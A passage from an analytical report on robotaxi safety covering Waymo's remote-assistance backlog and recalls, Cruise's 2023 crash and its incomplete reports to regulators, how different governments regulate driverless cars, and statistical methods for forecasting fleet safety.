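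Koopman told Fortune that the incident was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not handle so many requests at once, and that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. In January 2023 the city's transportation authority had warned the state in writing that robotaxis were blocking traffic for minutes to hours, often on downtown streets and bus routes.

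### How a backlog blocks a city

Waymo has not published its staffing, so this example uses invented numbers. A company has 800 cars in a city, and an agent takes 30 seconds to answer a question. If each car sends one question an hour, answering them takes 24,000 seconds of work each hour, which keeps about seven agents busy. If the traffic lights go out and each car sends a question every five minutes, 80 agents are busy. The company would need a few more agents in either case, because questions don't arrive evenly.

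If only 20 agents are on duty, they can answer 2,400 questions an hour, or three per car, so each car gets an answer every 20 minutes. The car drives for five of those minutes and stands still for the other 15. At any moment about 200 cars are moving, 20 are getting an answer and 580 are waiting for one.

The queue stops growing at that point because a stopped car sends no more questions. Three-quarters of the fleet would be stopped in the street until the lights came back, but a manager who watched only the length of the queue might think the situation was under control.

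The same arithmetic can be used to compare remedies:

| Change | Cars moving | Cars stopped in the street |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 600 |
| Double the agents to 40 | 400 | 400 |
| Halve the questions, to one every ten minutes | 400 | 400 |
| Park 580 cars out of the way | 200 | 20 |

Twenty agents can keep only about 200 cars moving, so parking most of the fleet clears the street without reducing the number of moving cars. This supports Koopman's view that Waymo should have suspended service earlier. But a manager would have to act while most cars can still reach a parking space, and passengers would have to get out or wait.

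Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of questions. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and was now giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue considerably, but it also removes some human checks, so the ADS has to be right more often without help. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and described more training for its emergency-line staff and a system for handling urgent problems first. It declined to say what its ratio of agents to cars was, how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

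Since July 1, 2026, California has required operators to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. Officials can also send a company an electronic message to keep its cars out of an emergency area. Operators must report cars that become immobilised in a traffic lane, including when several are stuck at once. But a stop counts only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The 63 retrievals in San Francisco would count, but a car that blocked a junction for 15 minutes and drove off once an agent responded would not.

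A single stopped car can also take first responders away from an emergency. School Bus Fleet reports that a police officer in Austin had to leave the scene of a mass shooting to move a stalled Waymo, and that first responders have stepped in on at least six similar occasions. San Francisco officials said that moving disabled robotaxis was not the city's responsibility, and Waymo's representatives agreed that emergency crews should be free for emergencies.

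### Closed lanes and police signals

Waymo's cars were driving into closed freeway lanes well before the November 2026 recall. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The automated driving system had either failed to recognise the works or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

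Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. New software made the cars better at recognising construction zones, ranked the zones higher among freeway hazards and slowed the cars in them. Waymo also let remote staff give more help to a car that had entered a construction zone. The cars began returning to freeways on June 25.

On November 5, three Waymos entered a closed construction area on US 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, by Rivers's account, police were running a rolling roadblock, weaving patrol cars across the lanes to hold traffic back, when a Waymo tried to overtake them and moved onto the shoulder before they blocked it. California's freeway ban took effect on November 11. In *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Paoletto (2026) reports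 that Waymo stressed that the construction incidents had caused no collisions or injuries and said it was working with the state to resume freeway trips.

The lack of injuries is weak evidence that the incidents were safe. If one in 200 cars entering an active work zone hit a worker (an invented rate), there would still be about an 89% chance that no one would be hit in 24 entries. Waymo's headline safety figures exclude freeways, so they can't be used to assess this risk.

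Waymo's other November recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car obeyed the officer at first, but something then temporarily blocked its view of them, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The ADS apparently did not treat the officer's last instruction as still in force, as a human driver would if a passing bus hid the officer. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6.

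Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that these cases are hard because driving is a social activity as well as a set of rules. When he first met a rolling roadblock, he had no idea what it was, but he slowed down because he could tell that a police car swerving with its lights on meant he shouldn't pass. He expects companies to solve such problems one recall at a time. He may be right, but the freeway recalls suggest that a single problem may take several recalls to fix.

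### What software can fix and what others must change

Some of these failures are Waymo's to correct, but in most of them somebody else could also reduce the danger:

| Failure | What the company can change | What others can change |
|---|---|---|
| Car leaves before the school bus does | Keep the car stopped until the arms retract | Schools can fit cameras and share bus locations |
| Agent gives a wrong answer | Train agents, seek a second opinion, wait when in doubt | Regulators can set standards for agents |
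| Too many questions in a power cut | Send fewer questions, add staff, park cars early | Cities can give signals backup power |
| Car enters planned roadworks | Recognise cones and signs, check lists of closures | Road authorities can publish accurate closures |
| Car misreads police | Remember instructions, yield to patrol cars | Police can send electronic warnings and learn how to stop the cars |

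Better information from road authorities would probably have helped in Phoenix, where the works were planned. It would have helped less in the Bay Area in May, where the cars drove between cones meant to keep them out. It could not have helped with the rolling roadblock, because police improvise those. An ADS is not ready for a city's freeways if it is safe only when the city has announced every change in advance.

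Companies can often act faster by restricting where the cars drive. When Waymo recalled its cars in spring 2026 for driving into flood water, it tightened the weather limits and updated the maps as an interim remedy, according to NHTSA. Such limits work if the company can predict where the danger will be. Waymo can avoid closed freeway lanes by staying off freeways, but it can't avoid every street where a school bus might stop without giving up much of its service on school days.

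Schools have some reason to resist paying for equipment to protect children from a private company's cars, but the equipment can also help protect them from human drivers. Koopman reports that only about 2% of drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras offend again. School Bus Fleet describes a device that sends a warning from a stopped bus to approaching vehicles. Software that received this signal directly would not need an agent to check whether the bus's lights were on, but it would still need to respond safely to buses without the device.

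Police signals are harder to handle, because people in the road can misuse a car that obeys them. Hogan asks what should happen if somebody who isn't an officer waves a robotaxi through a red light. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The ADS could refer every doubtful gesture to a remote agent, but if a power cut left officers directing traffic at junctions all over the city, those requests would recreate the backlog of December 2025.

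An earthquake that also cut the phone network would be worse, because agents couldn't answer any questions and electronic warnings from the police might not reach the company. San Francisco's supervisors have asked Waymo and the city's agencies to work out joint emergency plans, with help from a federal grant. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. After an earthquake, some of those responders might have to move the cars by hand.

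## Whether companies and regulators can be relied on

The fixes to how driverless cars handle school buses, dark traffic lights and closed lanes all began when somebody reported a problem. A company or an agency then had to investigate it, correct it and, in the worst cases, take cars off the road. Companies and agencies can fail at any of these tasks.

The jobs also form a chain, which fails if any one of them fails. Suppose disclosure, investigation, correction and stopping service each work 90% of the time, an invented figure, and fail independently. All four would then work only 66% of the time. Adding a second, equally reliable and independent route for disclosure, such as police reports, would raise disclosure to 99% and the chain to 72%. But the second route would add little if the police relied on the company's video. In the most serious institutional failure so far, the company's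 disclosure failed, and a second route revealed the failure.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. California approved Cruise's paid driverless service in August 2023. A week later, one of its cars collided with a fire truck, injuring a passenger, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to scale back.

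At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side at a green light. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against her signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

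Cruise later stated that its car "unavoidably struck her". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, disagreed with the two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned. The car more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Its camera recorded the Nissan hitting her, but the software then lost track of her. She was about 21 feet ahead when she re-entered its lane, and the car would have missed her if it had braked at once. The software sent the braking command half a second later, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph. A human driver probably could not have reacted in time, but an attentive one might have slowed on seeing her stranded in the next lane.

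The car ran over her and stopped, then moved off again a twentieth of a second later with her underneath. The software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and was trying to pull over to the kerb to minimise risk. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and stopped only because it detected a slipping wheel. Otherwise it might have gone on for 100 feet.

The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so this was another case of a system working as specified when the specification was bad. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds, but the car had already started moving without waiting for their advice. Koopman suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. He recommends that a car wait for a person's judgement after any collision, even if it blocks traffic.

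### What Cruise told officials

The remote staff, who were contractors, had seen and heard the crash. Nobody at Cruise appears to have called the emergency services, and a bystander called them two minutes later. Cruise classed the crash as minor for two hours. At 3:45 a.m. a message on its internal chat made the dragging clear, and more than 100 people at the company knew about it by the time Cruise was briefing officials.

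| Date in 2023 | Audience | What Cruise provided |
|---|---|---|
| October 3 | San Francisco officials | The full video, with a discussion of the dragging |
| October 3 | DMV | A video meeting. The DMV says Cruise did not disclose the dragging |
| October 3, morning | NHTSA | A spoken summary without the dragging, and a video that failed before that part |
| October 3, afternoon | NHTSA | A written report without the dragging, and a copy of the full video |
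| October 3 | News media | A video that ended at the impact |
| October 11 | NHTSA | A second written report without the dragging |
| October 13–16 | DMV | The full video |
| November 2 | NHTSA | A report that described the dragging, with a recall of 950 vehicles |

The DMV said it first heard of the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The chief executive resigned, ten other employees involved in the briefings left, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce.

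Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that nobody had set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Ten months later, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. The intent specified in that charge is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion.

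Smith (2024), a law professor, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that the firm's report left out General Motors' internal discussions. But the firm uncovered and published a great deal, for which prosecutors gave Cruise credit, and this evidence was more useful than the report's conclusions.

The penalties were small. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024), and the criminal fine was $500,000. Fortune (2024) reported that California's Public Utilities Commission could have sought $1.5 million and that Cruise offered $75,000. They settled for $112,500. Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman at least $8 million, several times the fines combined.

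General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi programme in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was probably one reason among several. But losing its permits had kept Cruise from running a driverless service in its main market for more than a year.

### Who approves a driverless car

California could stop Cruise quickly because it had issued permits that it could suspend. Other governments divide the work differently:

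| Place | What the company must show before launch | What happens after launch |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | It certifies for itself that the vehicle meets standards for brakes, lights and other equipment. It need not show NHTSA how well the software drives | It reports crashes and recalls defects. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall |
| California | It shows the DMV test results and operating plans, in stages, and gets a second permit from the Public Utilities Commission to charge fares | It reports to both agencies, and either can suspend a permit |
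| Britain (full scheme planned for 2027) | It shows the government that the car can drive itself safely and lawfully. The service also needs a licensed operator | It must keep meeting the test and share safety data. Regulators can fine it or suspend the car, and inspectors investigate incidents |
| European Union | It shows a national approval authority its safety analysis, test results and safety management. Member states decide where the car may operate | It reports safety incidents, and authorities can restrict or withdraw approval |
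| China | It shows city authorities test results at each stage, from a safety driver on board to an empty car | It reports crashes and driving data to the city, which can suspend the permit |

The American federal system works reasonably well for brakes, because a standard sets how they must perform and anyone can test them. No such standard exists for driving, so a Waymo with an unused steering wheel can meet every equipment standard without NHTSA examining its software.

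A robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals may get more federal scrutiny than one with them, because it may need an exemption from standards written for human drivers. In July 2026, NHTSA gave Amazon's Zoox the first exemption for commercial robotaxis of this kind. It allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) says the agency can now attach operating conditions to such exemptions and change them as the cars develop. NHTSA therefore has more direct control over Zoox's small fleet than over Waymo's much larger one, and this has little to do with which fleet is more dangerous.

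Tesla put its Cybercab on the road in Austin without an exemption, and NHTSA was investigating by September, according to Bode, a critic of the company who writes for Techdirt. Under self-certification, the company and the regulator argue about the rules after the public is already riding in the car. That is tolerable when the dispute is about mirrors, but much less so when it is about whether the software can detect a child.

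Britain's scheme looks stricter on paper. It makes a named company legally responsible for how the car drives. Giving regulators false safety information, or withholding it, is a crime for which senior managers can be liable. Under such a law, prosecutors could have examined who approved Cruise's reports as well as fining the company. But the full scheme is not yet running, so nobody knows how willing British officials will be to refuse or suspend a popular service.

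China's permits let cities expand a service gradually, though the early requirements are easy to meet. Under national rules from 2021, companies can carry passengers in trials, with a safety person on board, after as little as 1,000 km of testing on the chosen roads. At the American rate of 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, a human driver would have a 99.9% chance of covering that distance without a reported crash. Later national guidance requires at least one remote operator for every three driverless taxis, which addresses the staffing problem far more directly than any American federal rule. But the public can learn little about how well the system works. Baidu, for example, was silent about the Wuhan stoppage for a long time.

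On June 24, 2026, the United States, China, Japan and European countries voted for the first global rules on fully driverless cars. The draft required a safety case, a safety management system, testing, and monitoring after launch. One version is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, as European countries do. The other is for countries such as the United States, where it has no legal force until NHTSA writes it into American rules. A company could therefore have to submit a safety case in Germany but not in Arizona, although Germany and the United States both voted for the requirement.

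### New federal rules and fewer staff

NHTSA began work in March 2026 on performance standards for automated driving. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants tests of "behavioral competencies" and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The $5 million research project meant to inform the standards will last three years. Its early results could still help, but the project may not finish until the middle of 2029, months after the term ends in January.

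The law requires the standards to be objective, so that a manufacturer can be certain whether its car passes. This protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but it favours standards for behaviour that is easy to stage in a test, such as stopping for a dummy child. A track test can't easily show whether a company has enough staff for a power cut, or whether its managers pass on bad news.

The Department of Transportation published a national strategy in September, but it creates no binding duties, according to Fischer's *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (2026). Under the strategy, states remain responsible for licensing and traffic law, and the department promises faster exemptions. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, last revised in 2017, and the new version will cover remote assistance and emergency crews. Companies can already publish voluntary safety self-assessments.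 By March 2026, 33 had submitted one and 24 of these were public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

Meanwhile, NHTSA has had fewer people to do the work. According to press reports in spring 2025, it was on course to shrink from 772 employees to 555, a cut of 28%. Its automation safety office had reportedly lost about three of its seven staff that February. Officials argue that narrower crash reporting lets them focus on the cases that matter. Between June 2025 and July 2026, their contacts with companies after crash reports contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls.

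NHTSA's investigations usually take between 4 and 18 months. At its mid-2026 pace, Waymo would drive roughly 70 million miles in 4 months and 300 million in 18, using several versions of its software. A fault could appear, spread and disappear before an investigation ended. To keep up, NHTSA needs investigators who know the software well, and they are difficult to replace.

The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to prepare a safety case and would limit what states can do. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that a House subcommittee advanced it 12 to 11 in February 2026, after Debbie Dingell, one of its sponsors, had withdrawn her support. CongressDocket, an unofficial tracker, shows no later step.

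A larger transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, passed a House committee in May but had not become law by mid-November. Safety advocates say it would speed up the arrival of untested driverless vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). If Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, it has to start again, though Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the transport committee, does not want to rewrite it from scratch.

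### What a completed recall proves

In American law, a recall is a formal admission that a vehicle has a safety defect or does not meet a standard, together with a plan to correct it. The company must tell NHTSA within five working days of concluding that the vehicle has such a problem, notify owners and pay for the remedy. If the company refuses, NHTSA can order a recall.

The hard part of recalling ordinary cars is persuading owners to take them to a garage. A robotaxi company usually owns or controls its cars, so it can send new software to all of them in days, sometimes before it files the recall, and the cars may never leave service. The recall counts as complete once every car has the new software, whether or not the software fixes the problem.

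Suppose a faulty software release drives past one in every 500 stopped school buses it meets (an invented rate). After an update meant to fix the fault, the fleet meets 1,000 stopped buses and stops for all of them. If the update had changed nothing, there would still be a 13% chance of this result. The fleet would have to stop for about 1,500 buses in a row to rule out the old rate with 95% confidence, and 15,000 to show that the update had cut it by 90%. Engineers can replay the original incidents in simulation much sooner, but that would show only whether the new software handles those incidents, not whether it handles different ones, such as a bus on a hill at dusk.

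A software update can also introduce a fault, as one of Waymo's did before its school-bus recall. The Congressional Research Service notes that NHTSA sometimes keeps an investigation open to check whether a remedy worked. NHTSA could check this more quickly if, for every software recall, companies reported how often their cars encountered the situation that prompted it, before and after the update, including the times the cars handled it correctly.

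### Who decides what happens on a city's streets

San Francisco's fire chiefs complained about robotaxis for months before the Cruise crash, but the city could not keep them off its streets because California gives that power to the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission. In December 2023 San Francisco sued the commission over its August decision to let Waymo expand its paid service, arguing that the commission had disregarded evidence of danger to the public.

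Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017, so Austin's schools could ask Waymo to stay away during school-bus hours but could not force it to. Washington, D.C. controls its own streets, and on November 12, 2026, a council committee there blocked a bill to allow driverless taxis (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*).

Companies say that differing local rules would make a national service unworkable. A car can cross several city limits in one trip, and its software should not need a different standard for safe braking in each city. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, the SELF DRIVE Act would stop states and cities from banning the sale of a car whose maker had prepared a safety case that met the law's requirements. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety,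 a consumer group, had "grave concerns" about such a broad claim of federal authority. Replacing local control with safety cases would be particularly bad if federal officials had too few staff to examine them.

Local control has its own problems, because cities have interests other than safety. The Washington bill, described by Rogers (2026) in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, would have let the city set the ratio of remote staff to cars, which is plainly a safety matter. It would also have limited each company to 200 robotaxis and given human drivers bargaining rights, which are not a safety matter.

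The cap could be useful in a trial, but it would also slow the collection of evidence. In a year, the city could learn a good deal about injuries but very little about deaths. If each car drove 50,000 miles a year, close to Waymo's pace, 200 cars would cover 10 million miles. Over that distance, on streets like those in Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes but only two serious ones.

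A sensible division of responsibility would leave the design of the car to national regulators and give cities some control over its effects on their streets, because cities can't inspect neural networks but do know where parades and fires are. Britain's permits for driverless taxi services work partly this way, since a service that resembles a taxi needs the consent of the local taxi-licensing authority.

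San Francisco's leaders also turned to Congress in July 2026, backing a bill from Representative Kevin Mullin that would set national standards for keeping robotaxis out of emergency crews' way (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026). Traffic jams on July 4 had added to the complaints (DiFeliciantonio, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, 2026). A national rule on emergency scenes would suit both companies and cities, because fire engines need clear roads everywhere.

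### How far to trust the companies

Robotaxi companies know more about their cars than any regulator can. They have the recordings, the records of near misses and the engineers who can explain them. They also have strong commercial reasons to avoid a disaster, as Cruise's losses show. Waymo's own monitoring found the first known school-bus violation. When California closed its freeways to Waymo, the company also withdrew from freeways in other states. A regulator that assumed every company was probably lying would waste effort and discourage companies from reporting the problems they find.

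But Cruise had the same commercial reasons to be candid in October 2023, and it was not. Its managers felt besieged by bad publicity and concentrated on correcting the public story about the Nissan. Disclosing the dragging would have hurt the company immediately, while any harm from omitting it was uncertain and would come later.

An invented example shows which penalties can change that calculation. Suppose a company that honestly discloses an incident has a 20% chance of a suspension that would cost it $100 million, so disclosure has an expected cost of $20 million. If the company conceals the incident, there is a 50% chance that someone finds out. If the only penalty is a $2 million fine, concealment has an expected cost of $1 million, much less than disclosure. If discovery also brings a certain suspension, that expected cost rises to $51 million and disclosure becomes cheaper, unless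 the chance of discovery falls below about 20%.

Few managers would make this calculation openly, but it explains why the power to suspend a service matters more than fines of the size Cruise paid. It also explains why regulators need their own sources of information. Companies may find it tiresome to answer to several agencies with overlapping duties, but in Cruise's case the overlap let one agency learn from another what the company had left out.

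Commercial pressure is also weaker when a failure hurts other people more than the company. A fatal crash could ruin a robotaxi company, while a delayed ambulance may cost it almost nothing. And companies can choose which facts to publish. Waymo releases detailed crash comparisons but would not give senators' staff or San Francisco the remote assistance figures that would show how close it was to another backlog. Without those figures, the public may think the service is better than it is, even if the crash figures are accurate.

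### What outsiders could add

Independent auditors could compare a company's incident reports with records it has less reason to make look good, such as repair bills, emergency calls and insurance claims. If a company left out 5% of reportable incidents, an auditor who checked 60 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. Random checks would be poor at catching a case like Cruise's, in which the company reported the crash but omitted the worst part. An auditor would have to examine the full recording of every serious crash to catch that kind of omission.

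An auditor that depends on the company it audits for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, so a regulator could choose the auditor and bill the company. Auditors would also need engineers who understand the software. There may not be enough of these engineers, and the companies can usually pay them more than auditing firms can.

Mandatory mileage reports would be cheaper and would let outsiders calculate crash rates for Tesla and Zoox, as they already do for Waymo. Breaking the miles down by software release would also show whether a new version crashed more often, at least for common types of crash. Companies object that detailed reports reveal where they plan to expand. Giving regulators the figures immediately but publishing them a few months later would address most of that concern. An auditor could check the totals against the cars' odometers.

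Insurers have their own reason to check a company's safety claims, because they lose money if they believe a flattering account. They could demand near-miss data before setting a price, raise the premium after a bad software release, or refuse cover. But a company as rich as Alphabet can bear much of the risk itself, and then no outside insurer has a reason to look closely. California requires only $5 million of cover, less than Cruise reportedly paid one injured pedestrian. Insurers also have little interest in harm that nobody can claim for. If a robotaxi delayed an ambulance, the patient's family would struggle to prove that the delay had changed the outcome, so it might never appear in an insurer's figures.

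## Why the future record is hard to predict

An insurer that prices next year's cover for a robotaxi fleet has to predict crashes that haven't happened yet, and so does a regulator that lets the fleet grow. Both start from the crash record. But people use Waymo's record to support three different predictions: that the present fleet will stay as safe on its present streets, that it will stay as safe in new places and with many more cars, and that other companies' cars will become as safe. Each prediction relies on different conditions:

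| What has to hold | Same fleet, same streets | New places, many more cars | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Updates do no harm | It copes with local rules and habits | A different program works as well |
| Roads | Roadworks stay about as common | New roads are no harder | The company picks roads its cars can handle |
| Weather | Storms stay about as common | Snow and floods are no harder, or the cars stay parked | The company parks its cars in time |
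| Traffic mix | Cyclists, lorries and other robotaxis keep their present share | Local traffic is no more dangerous | The company's cars meet similar traffic |
| Staff per car | The ratio stays level | Hiring keeps up with the fleet | The company hires enough people from the start |
| Incentives | Caution still pays | Pressure to grow doesn't weaken it | A company with less money or time is as careful |

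### What happened when Waymo expanded

Atlanta is the best test so far of whether Waymo's safety carries over to a new city. Waymo's June announcement, *From the road* (2026), reports 86% fewer injury crashes over the first 5.4 million miles there than human drivers would have had. Three months and 3.2 million miles later, the reduction was 87%. In the first half of 2026, Waymo also connected its service areas around San Francisco Bay and expanded its airport service, while its overall reduction in injury crashes was 82% in both March and June.

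However, the overall injury-crash rate is a weak test of safety in any type of driving that accounts for few miles. If airport trips made up 3% of the miles and had three times the usual injury-crash rate (both figures are invented), the overall rate would rise by only 6%.

More cars mean more crashes. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, uses a dashboard that researchers built from government data to report that Waymos had 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 by October 5, 2026. But the company's crash rate fell from 57 per million miles in 2023 to under 6 in 2026. That fall gives no sign that growth made the cars more dangerous, but it is poor evidence that they became ten times safer, because looser federal reporting rules may explain part of it.

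Waymo's freeway service is the clearest case of a past record failing to predict later performance. Waymo's June recall was meant to keep its cars out of closed lanes, but similar incidents halted its freeway service again in November. California's restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. A forecast based on Waymo's low injury rate on city streets would have missed this problem, and one based on the completed recall would have wrongly assumed it was fixed.

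In November, Waymo also paused its San Francisco service after several of its cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The following Monday, it paused rides across the Bay Area before more storms arrived (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). Pausing is sensible, but it keeps the worst weather out of the crash record. The record would therefore be a poor guide to Waymo's safety if commercial pressure led the company to drive through storms.

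There is even less evidence about snow. According to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025), its cars could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, but the company was still working on snowier weather. Waymo opened its Denver service to public riders in September 2026, so the city's first winter of public driverless rides has barely begun.

The cars are changing too. Waymo opened its new Ojai vans to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*), after the period its latest crash comparison covers. Anyone using that comparison to forecast crashes, even on the same streets, has to assume that the vans are as safe as the cars it covers.

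### From a safe past to a safe future

Companies usually start with a few cars and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how much confidence this practice justifies. They calculated the probability that a fleet would complete a given amount of future driving without a mishap caused by its self-driving functions. They did not try to estimate a crash rate.

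The simplest version of the method needs one judgement from the engineers, the probability P that the system has no dangerous faults at all. As in the conservative method of Zhao and colleagues, everything else takes its least favourable value. Suppose the fleet has completed some amount of driving without a mishap and wants to do k times as much again. If x is the chance that a faulty fleet would have completed the past driving by luck, then:

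confidence = [P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)] ÷ [P + (1 − P)x], for the x that makes it smallest

Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that the fleet has no dangerous faults. The fleet has driven for a year without a mishap and stays the same size. The least favourable x for predicting the next five years is about 0.69, meaning that a faulty fleet would have had a 69% chance of a clean first year. The clean year therefore lowers the probability of faults only from 10% to about 7%. A faulty fleet would have a 16% chance of completing the next five years without a mishap, so the overall confidence in five clean years is 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.16, or about 94%.

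Most of that 94% comes from the engineers' initial 90%, and only a little from the year of driving. A growing fleet would also cover the five years' worth of future driving in much less than five years. If the company has always added cars at a steady rate and continues to do so, the 94% applies to the next 1.45 years, because total distance driven grows with the square of time and √6 − 1 = 1.45. If the fleet grew fivefold every year, close to the pace Waymo plans, the period would be about 13 months and would not lengthen as the company's driving record grew.

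Bishop and colleagues also show how a company could use the method to decide how fast to expand its fleet. In their example, if engineers are 80% sure that their cars have no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and want 90% confidence of no mishaps during testing, they can plan three times as much driving as they have completed. After one car drives safely for a month, the company can run three cars in the second month and nine in the third. At the end of the third month, the fleet has completed 13 vehicle-months, which supports another 39, enough to run nine cars for a little over four months.

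The method has strict conditions:

- The cars, their software and the way the company uses them stay the same.
- Future trips resemble past ones, so summer driving can't stand in for winter driving.
- No mishap has occurred.
- The engineers can justify their initial confidence.

The conditions suit driverless lorries in a mine better than cars on public roads. For a car that people could use anywhere, Bishop and colleagues think the method works only in the early months. A robotaxi in a bounded area is somewhere in between, but companies update its software often. The method is also too strict for a large fleet, since even a very safe fleet will eventually have a mishap caused by the software, and a single one would destroy all confidence in it.

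*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) relaxes the condition that trips must stay similar. In its example, a car has driven in winter, and engineers want to show that it fails in no more than one traffic situation in 1,000 in summer. The engineers start out 80% sure that it fails in no more than one in 10,000 in each season, and 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter. On those assumptions, 1,000 winter situations without a failure provide as much evidence as about 120 summer situations without one.

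Adding more winter driving helps less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous. Doubt about new conditions would be much greater for a fleet moving from Phoenix to a Denver winter. Few engineers could be 90% sure that Denver's winter was no more dangerous.

### How an update changes the forecast

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes to future work. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) doubts that data from earlier versions can support a reliability claim about new machine-learning software, because engineers can't explain well enough how the new version differs. But ignoring the earlier record altogether would be too pessimistic if most updates are small and engineers test them before release.

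An example with invented numbers shows how much a small doubt about an update matters. Suppose the current software has 0.01 serious crashes per million miles, and there is a 5% chance that a new release raises the rate to 0.1. Before the release has driven anywhere, its expected rate is:

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0145 per million miles

The expected rate is therefore 45% higher than the old one, even though the release is probably fine. Now suppose it drives 10 million miles without a serious crash. A good release would do that about 90% of the time (e^(−0.1)) and a bad one about 37% of the time (e^(−1)). The probability that the release is bad falls to:

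0.05 × 0.37 ÷ (0.05 × 0.37 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 2%

Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it would take about two and a half weeks to drive 10 million. Getting the probability of a bad release down to 0.1% would take about 44 million crash-free miles, or 11 weeks, and by then Waymo might have released another version. A single serious crash in the first 10 million miles would raise the probability to about 18%, which would justify an urgent investigation but not a firm conclusion.

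The result also depends on the 5% initial chance of a bad release, which nobody has measured. If it were 20%, the chance would still be 9% after 10 million crash-free miles. Small chances also add up over many releases. If each of ten releases independently had a 5% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad release would be 40%.

The good rate in the example is close to Waymo's actual rate of serious crashes. The human benchmark is about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a release ten times as dangerous would still be below it. A regulator that checked only whether Waymo still outperformed human drivers could miss a severe deterioration.

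Companies can reduce the harm from a bad update by giving it to a few cars first. If 5% of a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week received the update, those cars would need almost a year to drive 10 million miles. That is too slow to detect a rise in serious crashes, but minor injuries could give a much earlier warning. If the update raised Waymo's injury-crash rate tenfold, the company could expect two or three injury crashes in the first two weeks, instead of the usual 0.3 or so. This check would still miss a fault that increased only the severity of crashes, or one like Waymo's school-bus fault, which caused no collisions.

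### When one cause affects the whole fleet

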